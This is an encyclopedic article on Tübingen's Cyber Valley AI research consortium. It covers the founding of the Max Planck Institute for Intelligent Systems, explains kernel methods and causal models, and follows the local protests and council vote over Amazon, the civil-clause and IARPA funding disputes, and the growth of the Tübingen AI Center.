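# Tübingen and Cyber Valley: a German centre of machine-learning research and its local critics

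## The Max Planck Institute, Bernhard Schölkopf and the founding of Cyber Valley, 2011–2016

Tübingen is a university city of about 90,000 people on the river Neckar, about 30 kilometres south of Stuttgart, the capital of the German state of Baden-Württemberg. Its university dates from 1477 and had more than 28,400 students in 2016, according to Staatsministerium Baden-Württemberg's *Cyber Valley Kurzporträts der Partner* (2016). The city was long known for the humanities and for figures such as Hegel and Hölderlin. Since 2011 it has become one of Germany's main centres of machine-learning research. It is one of the two hubs of Cyber Valley, a consortium founded in 2016 in which the state, universities, the Max Planck Society and large companies work together on artificial intelligence (AI) research.

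Most of the AI institutes are well away from the old town, in a technology park on a hill called the Obere Viehweide ("upper cattle pasture"). The park is older than the institutes. Tübingen and the neighbouring city of Reutlingen set up a joint development company in 1999, and the park has existed since 2001, according to *Das Cyber Valley in Tübingen und die Transformation zum Rüstungsstandort*, an essay by Marischka (2018), a local political scientist and critic of the consortium. The park first specialised in biotechnology. Its model tenant was CureVac, which grew out of a university research group in 2000 and moved to the park in 2003 (Marischka, 2018).

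Machine learning is the study of methods by which a computer learns a task from examples instead of hand-written rules. To build a spam filter this way, an engineer collects thousands of messages that people have already sorted into spam and not spam, instead of listing forbidden words. She then runs a program that adjusts its internal numbers until its sorting agrees with theirs. The measure of the filter is how well it sorts messages that were not in the collection. *Verkübelt und verkabelt*, by the Tübingen scholars of culture Thiemeyer and Schaffarczik (2023), illustrates a built-in limit of the method with a system that has learned only to recognise apples and therefore classifies pears as apples too.

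### A metals institute changes its subject

The Max Planck Society, a publicly funded organisation that runs more than eighty research institutes, founded the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems (MPI-IS) on 18 March 2011 by converting its Institute for Metals Research in Stuttgart. The metals institute dated from 1921, and by 2009 four of its directors' posts were vacant and its survival was in doubt. According to *New name, new orientation*, MPI-IS's own history, the metals institute's acting director, Joachim Spatz, met Bernhard Schölkopf at a symposium on autonomous systems in Tübingen in January 2009. Schölkopf had been a director at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics since 2001. The two men and other specialists discussed a new institute, at first for Stuttgart alone. By the spring, the roboticist Stefan Schaal and the computer-vision researcher Michael J. Black,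 both then in the United States, had joined the talks, and the plan had grown to two sites.

The Max Planck Society defines an "intelligent system" as one that can adjust its own structure and properties to function in a complex and changing environment. The founders split the subject into perception, learning and action. The Tübingen site covered machine learning, image recognition, robotics and biological systems, and the Stuttgart site covered materials that learn, very small robots and self-organisation. Stuttgart could mostly reuse existing buildings, while Tübingen needed a new one, and the state cabinet approved more than €41 million for the project in February 2011, according to the society's *New research emphasis "Intelligent Systems"* (2011).

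The society said it chose Tübingen because the Max Planck institutes for Biological Cybernetics and for Developmental Biology were already on the hill, with the university's life-science institutes around them. Thiemeyer and Schaffarczik give the same reason and add that biology directly inspired a technology meant to imitate the brain's networks of nerve cells. The institute's history also suggests a more personal reason, that Schölkopf was already in Tübingen. The directors of Biological Cybernetics agreed to let him go although he was their youngest colleague and they knew his departure would leave them with an awkward age structure. Despite the stated link to biology, the work that had made his name came from statistics and geometry and had little biology in it.

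### Kernel methods

A support vector machine is a method for sorting things into two classes. Each example is a point x, a list of numbers such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, with a label c of either +1 or −1. The method separates the classes with a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and in general the set of all points where w·x + b = 0. Here w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and w·x is the inner product, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

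Many flat boundaries can usually separate the two classes. The support vector machine chooses the one with the widest empty strip around it, because a new example that differs a little from the old ones is then least likely to land on the wrong side. If w and b are scaled so that w·x + b equals exactly +1 and −1 at the nearest points on either side, the strip is 2/‖w‖ wide, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The optimisation problem is then to make ‖w‖ as small as possible while keeping c(w·x + b) ≥ 1 for every example. Only the points on the edge of the strip, called "support vectors", determine the boundary, so deleting all the other examples would leave it unchanged. Where the classes overlap, a softer version lets some points violate the condition but penalises each violation.

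Flat boundaries fail on many simple problems. If one class lies inside a circle and the other outside it, no straight line separates them. One remedy is to compute new features from the old ones. Replacing each point (x₁, x₂) with the three numbers (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²) turns the circular boundary x₁² + x₂² = r² into a flat one, the plane where the first and third numbers add up to r².

There can be too many new features to compute individually. An image of 16 by 16 pixels has 256 entries, which give about 9.5 billion different products of five entries. The kernel trick avoids computing these products. A support vector machine uses its data only through inner products between pairs of points, so it can work without the new features if an easily computed function, called a kernel, gives their inner products directly. For the three features above, the kernel is k(x, y) = (x·y)².

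If x = (1, 2) and y = (3, 1), their inner product is 1·3 + 2·1 = 5, and its square is 25. The corresponding feature vectors are (1, 2√2, 4) and (9, 3√2, 1), and their inner product is also 9 + 12 + 4 = 25. For the image, calculating the result without the feature vectors takes 256 multiplications, a sum and a fifth power. The popular Gaussian kernel, which depends only on the distance between two points, corresponds to infinitely many features, so its feature vectors cannot be written out in full.

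Bernhard Boser, Isabelle Guyon and Vladimir Vapnik had combined the wide-strip idea with kernels in 1992. Schölkopf worked with Vapnik at Bell Laboratories as a doctoral student, and much of his own work showed how widely kernels could be used beyond classification. In 1998 he, Alexander Smola and Klaus-Robert Müller applied them to principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the few directions in which a dataset varies most. Their version finds curved patterns that the ordinary one misses, and other researchers soon adapted many other classical methods in the same way.

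Kernel methods have two weaknesses that mattered more as data sets grew. In their basic form, they compare every example with every other, so a million examples require a trillion kernel values. Also, a person has to choose the kernel, whereas deep learning, which trains networks with many layers, learns useful features from the data. By 2016 interest had shifted towards deep learning. When Bosch endowed a chair at Tübingen as part of Cyber Valley, the founding documents gave its field as machine learning, "in particular" deep learning.

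### From prediction to cause

Schölkopf's research had also shifted, to a weakness shared by kernel machines and deep networks. Both learn statistical associations, which can hold in the training data but fail on other data. He and his colleagues wanted to model the processes that produce the data.

Their basic tool is the structural causal model, which goes back mainly to the American computer scientist Judea Pearl. It assigns each variable an equation that computes it from its direct causes and a random disturbance, and it assumes that the disturbances are independent of one another. For altitude A, in kilometres, and air temperature T, in degrees Celsius, a crude model would be:

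A := U₁  
T := 15 − 6.5·A + U₂

The sign := means that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side, and not the reverse. U₁ stands for whatever determines a place's location, and U₂ stands for weather.

In this model, observing a temperature differs from setting it. Somebody who reads 2 °C on a thermometer can infer that she is probably at around 2 kilometres, since 15 − 6.5·2 = 2. If she instead cools the air to 2 °C herself, the second equation is replaced with T := 2. The first equation stays the same, so the altitude does not change, and the temperature no longer gives any information about it. Raising the place by a kilometre, however, would cool it by 6.5 degrees. This asymmetry cannot be found from the data alone, because a table of altitudes and temperatures fits p(A)·p(T|A), the distribution of altitudes times that of temperatures at each altitude, exactly as well as it fits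 p(T)·p(A|T).

Schölkopf and his long-time collaborators Dominik Janzing and Jonas Peters argue that the two formulas also differ because of the principle of independent mechanisms. Each mechanism in a causal system gives no information about the others and does not influence them, so one can change while the rest stay the same. Suppose that valleys are cold on 20 per cent of days and mountain sites on 80 per cent, because of physics that is the same everywhere. In a flat country, 90 of 100 weather stations are in valleys. On an average day 18 valley stations and 8 mountain stations report cold, so a cold reading comes from a mountain 31 per cent of the time. In an alpine country with 50 stations of each kind, the figures are 10 and 40, and the share is 80 per cent. Only the geography differs, so the causal rule, from altitude to temperature, holds in both countries, while the reverse rule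 from the flat country is badly wrong in the alpine one.

This is a calculable version of the apples-and-pears problem. A model that predicts altitude from temperature may work extremely well in flat country, and further testing there would not reveal its fault.

Data can sometimes reveal which of two variables causes the other, even when nobody can experiment. In 2008 Patrik Hoyer, Schölkopf and colleagues showed that if an effect is a curved function of its cause plus independent noise, then in general no model of that kind fits in the opposite direction. Researchers can therefore fit a model in each direction and check which one leaves noise unrelated to the supposed cause. Kernels provide a good test for this. The evidence on real data is modest. In 2016 Joris Mooij, Schölkopf and colleagues tried such methods on about a hundred pairs of measured variables whose causal direction was known,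 such as altitude and temperature. The noise method, one of the best overall, was right 63 per cent of the time, give or take 10 points, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The method also assumes that no hidden third factor drives both variables.

All this assumes that someone has already defined the variables. A camera records pixels, and no single pixel causes anything of interest. Causal representation learning, a programme that Schölkopf and colleagues set out in 2021 in *Toward Causal Representation Learning*, aims to learn the variables from the pixels, including quantities such as the position of an object or the direction of the light, along with the causal model that connects them. Such a network should need to relearn only the part that has changed, so if the light is different, what it has learned about shapes should still apply.

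Francesco Locatello, Schölkopf and colleagues raised the hardest objection in 2019, when they proved that no method can recover the separate factors behind a set of data without further assumptions. Infinitely many sets of factors would generate the same data. They also trained more than 12,000 models and found that settings and random starting values often mattered more than the choice of method. Later work therefore adds information, such as pictures of one scene before and after an intervention, or data from several environments. Proofs that these additions make the factors recoverable depend on assumptions that are difficult to check outside a simulation.

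The theory also faces a practical objection. In 2020 Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz compared methods designed to carry over to new environments, including one inspired by causality, on seven image collections. They found that ordinary training, carefully tuned, did as well as any of them. The promised gain in robustness had therefore not yet shown up on standard tests, although this does not refute the theory.

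Work from 2025 shows one way the programme has adapted to large networks. In *Do-PFN*, Jake Robertson, Schölkopf and colleagues generated artificial data sets from a wide variety of structural causal models, including the results of interventions, and trained a single network on them. Given a new table of plain observations, the network predicts what an intervention would do, without needing a causal diagram. It did this accurately in tests that were largely synthetic. The method still depends on assumptions, which researchers now make when they choose the causal models for training, and a real case unlike any of those models could still mislead the network. A similar approach, training on simulations of a known mechanism, has already worked in astronomy. In the same year, Maximilian Dax, Schölkopf and colleagues presented a network that infers the properties of two merging neutron stars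 from their gravitational waves in about a second, fast enough to help astronomers point their telescopes.

### The founding of Cyber Valley

MPI-IS gave the region a research institute but no industry around it. The Max Planck Society took the initiative to add that industry, and the partners launched Cyber Valley on 15 December 2016 in the Neues Schloss, a former royal palace in Stuttgart. Winfried Kretschmann, the state's minister-president, announced the aim of building "not only the best machines" but also the cleverest (Max Planck Society, *Go-ahead for Cyber Valley*, 2016). The partners signed a letter of intent that day (Universität Stuttgart, *Start des Cyber Valley Baden-Württemberg*, 2016).

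The official announcement, Staatsministerium Baden-Württemberg's *Cyber Valley* (2016), lists the partners as the state, the universities of Stuttgart and Tübingen, MPI-IS, and the companies Bosch, Daimler, Porsche, BMW, ZF Friedrichshafen and Facebook. Five of the six companies made cars or parts for them, and their executives talked mostly about driving. BMW's head of AI expected the technology to bring autonomous cars within reach, and Porsche wanted young researchers to train in Germany, according to Staatsministerium Baden-Württemberg's *Cyber Valley Statements der Partner* (2016).

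The state promised more than €50 million "in the coming years". A background paper from the same day, Staatsministerium Baden-Württemberg's *Cyber Valley*, put the core partners' total spending over five years at a "high double-digit" number of millions, with the state in the lead. Marischka wrote in 2018 that industry meant to add about as much as the state. The only figure per company comes from Max Planck Society's *Amazon wants to join Cyber Valley*, which says each industrial partner was to give €1.25 million towards research groups, or €8.75 million for seven companies. Endowed chairs were additional, but public money clearly paid for most of the research programme at the start.

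It was to pay for people above all:

- Nine research groups came first, five at MPI-IS and four at the universities, with money from the state, the companies and several foundations. Five more were to follow at MPI-IS.
- Of ten new professorships, the universities would fund four as "bridges" to MPI-IS, the state another four, and companies the last two. Bosch endowed the chair in Tübingen, and Daimler one in Stuttgart on entrepreneurship in the digital transformation.
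- A joint graduate school, the International Max Planck Research School for Intelligent Systems, would open in the summer of 2017 and train up to 100 doctoral students.

A shared building was to come in a second phase. According to the background paper, the society would choose group leaders for their scientific excellence and they would bring their own topics, so nobody could yet say what the groups would study. The fields of the two company chairs, however, were already set.

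Half a year later, 100 people from 24 countries had applied to lead the nine groups, and 362 had applied to the graduate school, according to the Ministerium für Wissenschaft, Forschung und Kunst Baden-Württemberg (*Cyber Valley zieht Spitzenforscher aus aller Welt an*, 2017).

The founders wanted new companies as well as research, and they named Stanford University's role in Silicon Valley as their model. They argued that in AI the path from basic research to a product is often very short, so science and business should work side by side and researchers should get help commercialising their results. Looking back in Cyber Valley's *2016* (2026), Black called the start-ups "always the goal". Schölkopf, by then also scientific director of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, recalled a broader purpose there, the belief that AI could change the world and the wish that it should do so for the better.

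Facebook soon stopped appearing among the named partners. It had stood out from the start as the only company without a profile or statement in the state's press kit. The Ministerium für Wissenschaft, Forschung und Kunst Baden-Württemberg still listed it on 9 July 2017. When the Max Planck Society named the industrial partners that October, Facebook was missing and IAV, a Berlin engineering firm, had been added. That list began with "such as", so it may have been incomplete, but by July 2018 Marischka had noticed that the consortium no longer counted Facebook as a member. None of these accounts gives a reason.

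The most likely explanation is that Facebook never got beyond the letter of intent. In 2025 the science ministry listed the starting dates of Cyber Valley's partnerships in reply to a state parliamentarian (Miller, 2025, *Beziehungen zwischen dem Cyber Valley und dem Landkreis Böblingen*). The list does not include Facebook, and the partnerships it gives for the original industrial partners all began between July and December 2018, at least a year and a half after the ceremony.

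Amazon was not one of the companies that launched Cyber Valley in 2016, and Cyber Valley's own timeline dates Amazon's entry to October 2017. Yet the Max Planck Society's *Cyber Valley*, a web page of the Tübingen campus, names Amazon as a founding partner, and the anniversary account of 2026 includes it among the members "at its founding". The contract dates may explain the discrepancy. By the ministry's list, Amazon's partnership began on 1 December 2018, five days before that of Bosch, so Amazon can be called a founder if the founding is dated from the contracts.

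## Amazon's arrival and the protests against Cyber Valley, from 2017

In October 2017, Amazon announced that it wanted to join Cyber Valley. Besides offering the €1.25 million that industrial partners usually gave for research groups, the company planned to open its own research centre beside MPI-IS, with 100 highly skilled jobs, and to fund research awards of €420,000 a year for the institute's doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, according to the Max Planck Society. Two of the institute's directors, Schölkopf and Black, were to support the centre as "distinguished Amazon scholars". Amazon had just bought Body Labs, a New York company that Black had co-founded to commercialise methods for capturing human shape and motion in 3D.

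The consortium wanted a large American technology company for its infrastructure and know-how but, according to Thiemeyer and Schaffarczik, mainly because such a partner would be evidence of the consortium's importance. Opponents objected that Amazon gathers data without people's knowledge and keeps its algorithms secret. They also had a specific decision to try to block, because Amazon wanted to build on municipal land and the city council had to vote on the sale.

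### The rallies and the occupation of 2018

The opponents formed the Alliance against Cyber Valley in 2018. In Berliner Gazette's *NoCyberValley* they describe themselves as a loose group, open to anyone interested. They held their first rally on 6 July 2018, "against the sell-out of the city, the university and the knowledge". In their call, reprinted in Junge Welt's *Dokumentiert* (2018), the organisers complained that the partners had declared the Neckar valley a "Cyber Valley" without public discussion. They also warned of surveillance, military use and rising property prices. Marischka and Wetzel's *Die Produktionsbedingungen Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2020), which sides with the protesters, reports that soon after the rally activists heckled an event where the mayor, Boris Palmer, and Schölkopf presented the project with no critic on the podium.

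On 29 November 2018 about 200 people marched through Tübingen for "science for the people" and against science for industry, surveillance and war. The figure comes from *(Antimilitaristischer)Protest gegen KI-Forschungscluster in Tübingen*, a chronology by the German pacifist association DFG-VK. After the march, students occupied a lecture hall in the Kupferbau, the university's central lecture building, and held talks and workshops there until shortly before Christmas. They also disrupted the re-election of the university's rector and planted trees on the plot meant for Amazon.

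People who worked at the university describe the occupation as polite. Regina Ammicht Quinn, an ethicist there, recalls in Cyber Valley's *2018* (2026) that the occupiers played chess in the afternoons and cleared away their sleeping bags so that she could hold a lecture on discrimination by algorithms. Philipp Hennig, a professor of machine learning, arrived to teach and took a few moments to realise that the banners were about his own field. He invited the protesters to argue with him in front of his students. He says researchers had never tried to explain their work to the town because it had not occurred to them that anyone would want to know. The university's leadership eventually agreed to a public debate, in which the rector and two computer science professors faced the Alliance in a packed hall.

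The occupiers published a list of demands on 1 December. According to Thiemeyer and Schaffarczik, they wanted a share in the university's decisions, better basic funding, a strong civil clause and more openness about externally funded research. A resolution in the European Students' Union's *BM75* (2018) added affordable housing and student grants. The resolution is poor evidence of independent support because the occupiers helped to write it, according to *Solidarität mit der Besetzung des Kupferbaus in Tübingen* (2018) by fzs, the German student federation that proposed it.

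Ammicht Quinn nevertheless said in 2026 that in her opinion the protesters "did not formulate any concrete demands". The published list contradicts her, and she herself then names "Amazon not in Tübingen!" as the main demand. She is more convincing when she says that the university could not easily have solved the problems they raised. Much of its basic funding depended on the state and the city owned the building plot, although the civil clause was the university's own rule.

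### The council vote of 2019

In 2019 the Alliance concentrated on the land sale. Its campaign, "Amazon is not a good neighbour!", used information stalls, street theatre and a clown at the city festival. Some shopkeepers put up posters against the company. On 10 October demonstrators marched through the old town to the town hall while the council was meeting. According to DFG-VK, only Left party councillors came out to talk to them.

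That month the council also discussed a plot for Bosch. The Left's councillors wanted the city to lease the land instead of selling it, apply the civil clause there, require collectively agreed wages and reserve half of the planned flats for people entitled to subsidised housing. Palmer replied that this would end the project at once. The local newspaper, the *Schwäbisches Tagblatt*, took his side. In a passage quoted in Marischka (2020), it argued that AI would come whatever people in Tübingen said, and that without them it would come from the United States and China, with no ethical control and no local jobs.

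The university also pressed the council to approve Amazon. In the university's *Entscheidung für den Forschungsstandort notwendig* (2019), the rector, Bernd Engler, warned that a refusal would send a "devastating signal" to AI researchers far beyond Germany. The federal government and the Humboldt Foundation were then offering up to 30 professorships to leading AI researchers from abroad, and the university was competing for some of them.

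The council voted on the sale on 14 November 2019. Some visitors sang a song written for the occasion, and others stood with a banner between Palmer and the councillors and shouted slogans until the police forced them out. One activist began reading aloud from a German army paper that describes the latest civilian research as a key to affordable military AI, and the police removed him too. The sale passed with 22 votes out of a possible 41, and most party groups were divided.

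Palmer opened his New Year's speech two months later, *Neujahrsrede von Oberbürgermeister Boris Palmer* (2020), with the quarrel. He said that the town hall had never before needed police to secure a vote, and that 74 per cent had rejected Amazon in a poll by a regional newspaper, the *Reutlinger General-Anzeiger*. He did not say how many people had answered or how the paper had found them, so the figure is best treated as a survey of readers who chose to reply and cannot be read as the view of the city. Thiemeyer and Schaffarczik thought the active protesters were a fairly small group with a considerable number of sympathisers.

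From October 2020, three activists received penalty orders for trespass. One went to court, where Palmer was among the witnesses, and on 1 December the judge fined the activist 50 daily rates of €30, or €1,500. The other two then dropped their objections and paid. The last rally in DFG-VK's chronology took place on 23 March 2021. The vote had removed the protest's immediate aim, and the pandemic lockdowns also did much to end it. Amazon opened its centre in February 2023.

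### Amazon's conduct and the housing market

Palmer conceded nearly all of the critics' charges against Amazon as a business. In his speech he said it was indisputably correct that the company competed unfairly, avoided almost all tax, offered badly paid jobs without collective agreements, contributed to the decline of town centres and interfered in local politics in the United States. He said he respected the councillors who had voted no for these reasons.

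He answered that a no vote would have changed none of it. Finance ministers decide what tax Amazon pays, minimum-wage laws and trade unions affect its warehouses, and shoppers can protect local shops themselves. He said a refusal would only have harmed Cyber Valley, and he appealed to the sociologist Max Weber, who held that politicians must answer first for the consequences of their decisions. The argument is sound on tax and wages, because the council had no power over either. The predicted harm to Cyber Valley is more doubtful. Palmer and Engler both asserted it, but neither showed that any researcher or company would have stayed away, and nobody could test the prediction after the yes vote.

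Marischka made a broader case in his book on the consortium, *Cyber Valley – Unfall des Wissens* ("accident of knowledge", 2020). He draws on the economist and writer Nick Srnicek, who defines a platform as digital infrastructure through which two or more groups interact. The platform's owner stands between these groups and can record what they do. A platform becomes more useful to each user as more people use it, so platforms tend towards monopoly. Marischka writes that Amazon ran its online shop at a loss for years and now earns its real profit by renting out computing power and data analysis. He cites the German federal police, who stored their body-camera recordings with Amazon, reportedly because no other provider qualified.

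On the basis of this analysis, he criticised fellow opponents who were outraged by Amazon but regarded Bosch as a friendly family firm. Bosch, he wrote, makes many of the sensors that surveillance requires and works under the same economic pressures. Palmer had also noticed that Bosch met little criticism, although its planned centre, with 700 jobs, was seven times the size of Amazon's. He had concluded instead that the city had quarrelled over one American company and not over AI research.

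The difference in size also matters for housing. Palmer asked why 100 more jobs should be a problem when the city had added almost 10,000 in a decade. His argument is convincing for Amazon alone, since 100 jobs is about five weeks' growth at that rate, but the critics had objected to Cyber Valley as a whole. Bosch and Amazon together planned 800 jobs, close to a year's growth, or 900 if Amazon's centre reached the 200 employees that Marischka and Wetzel expected. Research institutes and start-ups added further jobs. Neither side measured how much any of these employers contributed to the rise in rents.

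### Company money and public research

The critics also complained that companies would profit from research they paid little for. DFG-VK says the companies "hardly" contributed to the cost and could patent the results of publicly funded research.

The known sums mostly support the first half of this. The seven companies' €8.75 million is the low estimate. Marischka and Wetzel put the required payments at up to €2 million per company, or at most €14 million in all. These estimates amount to between 18 and 28 cents for every euro of the state's first €50 million. The partners did not publish the cost of the two endowed chairs, but together the chairs would have had to cost at least €36 million for industry to match the state. Amazon's research awards would add €2.1 million over five years. Marischka reported in 2018 that industry intended to match the state's funding. If it did, most of its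 money must have gone into things other than the common fund, such as the companies' own laboratories.

Although their payments were small, companies had other ways to affect research. They sat on the board that decides on grants from the fund, alongside representatives of politics and science, according to the University of Stuttgart's *Cyber Valley establishes Public Advisory Board* (2019). DFG-VK objected most sharply to the two Max Planck directors, who were paid by both the German state and Amazon. The Max Planck Society presented this arrangement as cooperation that would help train young researchers.

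In 2022, Amazon and the Max Planck Society set up a Science Hub in Tübingen, Amazon's first outside the United States. According to the Max Planck Society, Amazon provided almost €700,000 for the first of five planned years. The agreement covers four Max Planck institutes, settles intellectual property questions in advance and lets Max Planck scientists work part-time at Amazon. One of the first projects was to compute a customer's body shape under clothing, so that online shoppers return fewer clothes. Six doctoral fellowships went to research on causality, including one for a project with Schölkopf's department on combining separate data sets.

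Schölkopf had worked on causality long before Amazon arrived, so the fellowships are not evidence that the company redirected his research. But through them Amazon pays for the parts of public research that it can use, and over time this can change which subjects grow. Thiemeyer and Schaffarczik see knowledge moving more easily into products and the boundary between public and private interests becoming harder to find.

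The contracts might have settled some of this, but the partners kept them secret. DFG-VK says they had earlier promised openness. Neither Palmer's speech nor Engler's appeal addresses this objection. The starting dates that the science ministry released in 2025 do not show who owns the results.

### The civil clause and the intelligence agency

The University of Tübingen has a civil clause in the preamble to its constitution, under which teaching, research and study should serve peaceful purposes, enrich the coexistence of peoples and take account of the need to preserve the natural foundations of life. The Alliance wanted the clause to cover the whole technology park, including its companies. According to DFG-VK, all the institutes and companies involved refused.

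The two sides often addressed different questions when they argued about military research. Cyber Valley's spokespeople said that it did none. The university said its civil clause ruled out such research, but admitted that the results of basic research can also serve harmful ends. The head of the *Schwäbisches Tagblatt* newsroom wrote that a bread knife remains a bread knife even if somebody kills with it. But the critics had rarely alleged weapons research, as Marischka (2020) notes in *Cyber Valley, MPG und US-Geheimdienste*. They claimed that the region would become an arms-industry location whatever the researchers intended. Cyber Valley's specialities included computer vision, which both drones and driverless cars need. Three of its partners (Daimler, ZF and Amazon) supplied armed forces, and the consortium aimed to turn results into products quickly.

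In the spring of 2020 the critics found a more specific case in a Cyber Valley research group led by Fabian Sinz, which listed IARPA, the joint research agency of the US intelligence services, among its funders. The money came from a programme called MICrONS, whose scientists recorded the activity and mapped the wiring of about 100,000 nerve cells in the part of a mouse's brain that handles vision. They hoped this would lead to better algorithms, since a machine needs thousands of pictures to learn to recognise dogs, while a child can do it after seeing one. Matthias Bethge, a Tübingen neuroscientist, had joined the bid for the project under Andreas Tolias of Baylor College of Medicine in Houston.

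Sinz told the *Reutlinger General-Anzeiger* that this was "free basic research" and that he had no interest in working for an intelligence service. Baylor held the grant and had passed part of the work to Tübingen. Sinz said that nothing was secret and that he could put everything his group did on the internet. The university said it had examined the project beforehand and found it harmless, and its spokesman said that no intelligence service could use any of it.

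Marischka replied by citing IARPA's 2014 presentation to applicants, which described the programme as applied research for the intelligence services and said that breaking a complex scene into its objects had many uses in their work. It also said that researchers generally had to submit publications to the agency first and that the agency had a right to object, though individual contracts could differ. Sinz's group said on its website that it was free to choose what, when and where it published.

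The MICrONS scientists published their main results in *Nature* in April 2025 and put the data online, which supports what Sinz said about secrecy. But the spokesman's claim was much too strong, because an intelligence service can use published results like anyone else, and IARPA paid for the work in the hope of using it. Whether the project broke the civil clause depends on whether the researchers' peaceful purpose or the funder's national security purpose counts, which the clause does not specify.

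When Left party members of parliament asked about it in June 2020, the federal government declined to rule on it and left civil clauses to the universities and the states. It acknowledged an "abstract danger" that a foreign intelligence service involved in university research might obtain information, sabotage studies or influence findings (Bundesregierung, *Engagement ausländischer Geheimdienste beim Cyber Valley bei Tübingen*). The wider argument was still going on in the summer of 2026, when Scientists for Future, an association of researchers, asked German universities to keep and develop their civil clauses and to leave military research mostly to other institutions (*Militarisierung von Wissenschaft und Forschung*, 2026).

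### What the protests changed

The critics lost the city council vote on Amazon and did not get the civil clause extended to the technology park. Their main institutional result was the Public Advisory Board, which first met in September 2019. Some of the councillors who had to vote on Amazon had pushed for such a body. The board elected Ammicht Quinn as its spokesperson at its second meeting, the day before the council vote.

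The state's science minister appointed the members of the Advisory Board. University of Tübingen's *Prof. Dr. Regina Ammicht Quinn elected Spokesperson of the Advisory Board* (2019) lists ten members, including a philosopher of technology, a retired Max Planck director, the founder of an AI start-up that studies bee deaths, a Fridays for Future activist and a Tübingen city councillor. They examine the ethical and social effects of proposals before the board of the research fund decides on them. Their role is advisory, and Ammicht Quinn says they never saw themselves as a body of moral control. Cyber Valley (2019) reported that one of their first recommendations was for scientists to consider possible applications at an early stage.

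The board reviews only proposals from the two universities and MPI-IS for money from the companies' common fund, according to Cyber Valley's *Public Advisory Board*. It does not review what Amazon or Bosch studies in its own laboratory, a gap that had already troubled councillors before the vote. Marischka complained that the board had never raised the IARPA money, but that money came through Houston, not the fund, so the board had no proposal to review. Several of the matters people had protested about were therefore outside the board's remit.

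The board still existed in 2026, with Ammicht Quinn as spokesperson and a seat for the city council. Its members also included Patrick Klügel, who had been Cyber Valley's public engagement manager in 2021 and was now at the university. The board had become much less visible. Cyber Valley's list of news about it contains nothing between an August 2022 item on AI in migration and the anniversary article of March 2026.

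The protests had a clearer effect on public discussion. Thiemeyer says they were the reason he and his colleagues took up the subject and made an exhibition, "Cyber and the City", at the city museum. Twelve students of cultural studies and twenty of machine learning developed it with the museum over three semesters. It opened in February 2023, the same month as Amazon's centre, and ran until January 2024. Cyber Valley also counts a citizens' council on AI, its regular public dialogues and its campus tours among the protests' results. In July 2026 Schaffarczik gave a public university lecture in the Kupferbau on the history of the Obere Viehweide and Cyber Valley.

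## How the institutes and the consortium grew, 2018–2026

Tübingen's public AI research grew quickly while the town argued about Amazon. Between 2018 and 2024, a national AI centre, a university research cluster, a company to manage the consortium and a privately endowed institute were set up alongside MPI-IS. They have different funders but share many staff.

### The Tübingen AI Center

The Tübingen AI Center began as a federal project. According to the University of Tübingen's *Tübingen to host one of four new Competence Centers for Machine Learning* (2018), Germany's research ministry picked Tübingen in October 2018 as one of four sites for national competence centres, and the university and MPI-IS were to work on robust learning algorithms at the Tübingen centre. The ministry gave about €6.6 million for the first four years, according to Image Reports' *Competence centres for AI and machine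 learning to open in Germany*. Matthias Bethge, the neuroscientist who had also joined the bid for the MICrONS mouse-brain project, coordinated the centre.

Project grants end after a few years, so a centre funded by them can offer few people a lasting job. From July 2022 the Tübingen centre and four others received institutional funding instead. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Permanent funding for AI competence centers in Germany*, Tübingen's share is nearly €20 million a year. The federal government and the state each pay about half. The federal half is about six times the yearly value of the first grant. One year of the new funding is also more than double the €8.75 million that seven companies were to give Cyber Valley's research groups in total.

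The university's project entry *Tübingen AI Center* also uses the word "permanent", but Cyber Valley's *National Research Center for AI in Tübingen celebrates inception*, on the inauguration in July 2023, reports that funding is guaranteed until at least 2028. Both can be right if the two governments intend to keep the centre but have set its budget only that far ahead. At the inauguration, the centre planned to double its founding team of professors, Max Planck directors and group leaders. It has since grown to 25 groups with more than 300 scientists.

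### The Cluster of Excellence

The AI Center works mainly on the methods of machine learning. The university's Cluster of Excellence, "Machine Learning: New Perspectives for Science", applies those methods in other fields. Its members include physicists, linguists, geoscientists, medical researchers, philosophers and ethicists. The philosophers and ethicists study how the scientist's role changes when an algorithm contributes to a discovery, according to the project record of the German Research Foundation (DFG). Ulrike von Luxburg and Philipp Berens led the cluster in its first years. Von Luxburg works on the theory of machine learning, and Berens applies machine learning to medicine and neuroscience.

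Universities win such clusters in a national competition, and the federal and state governments fund them. Tübingen's started in 2019 as one of 57, each with up to €50 million over seven years, according to its profile on the job board Academic Positions. That is at most about €7 million a year. In May 2025 the cluster won a second term, as one of 70. The new funding runs for seven years from 1 January 2026, according to IWM's *Cluster of Excellence ‘Machine Learning’ at the University of Tübingen* (2025). IWM, a Tübingen institute that studies learning with digital media, is one of the cluster's partners.

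The university names gravitational waves as one of the subjects of the first term. When two black holes spiral into each other, they stretch and squeeze space very slightly, and detectors in the United States and Italy record this as a faint signal in heavy noise. Fifteen numbers describe such a merger, including the two masses, the spins, the distance and the position in the sky. Physicists want to know which combinations of these numbers fit a recording, and how well. The standard programs try combinations one after another, compute the wave that each would produce and compare it with the data, which takes on the order of a day for a single event.

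Maximilian Dax, Jakob Macke, Schölkopf and colleagues did most of this computing in advance. Macke and Schölkopf were members of the cluster, and the team included physicists from the Max Planck Institute for Gravitational Physics in Potsdam. The team simulated millions of mergers for which they knew the fifteen numbers, added realistic detector noise, and trained a network to turn a recording into a probability distribution over those numbers. In 2021 they tried it on eight real events. The results closely matched those of the standard programs, and each analysis took a minute or less.

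A network can also be badly wrong and give no sign of it, so in 2023 the group added a check. The network proposes many combinations θ from its own distribution, q(θ|d), where d is the recording. Each proposal then gets a weight:

w = p(d|θ)·p(θ) / q(θ|d)

The top line comes from physics, not from the network. It is the probability of the recording if θ were true, multiplied by how plausible θ was beforehand. The weights are all equal if the network is exactly right, but if it is wrong, a few proposals carry most of the weight and the sample's effective size is smaller than the number of proposals. The effective size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For four proposals, it is four if the weights are equal and 64/28, or about 2.3, if they are 1, 1, 1 and 5.

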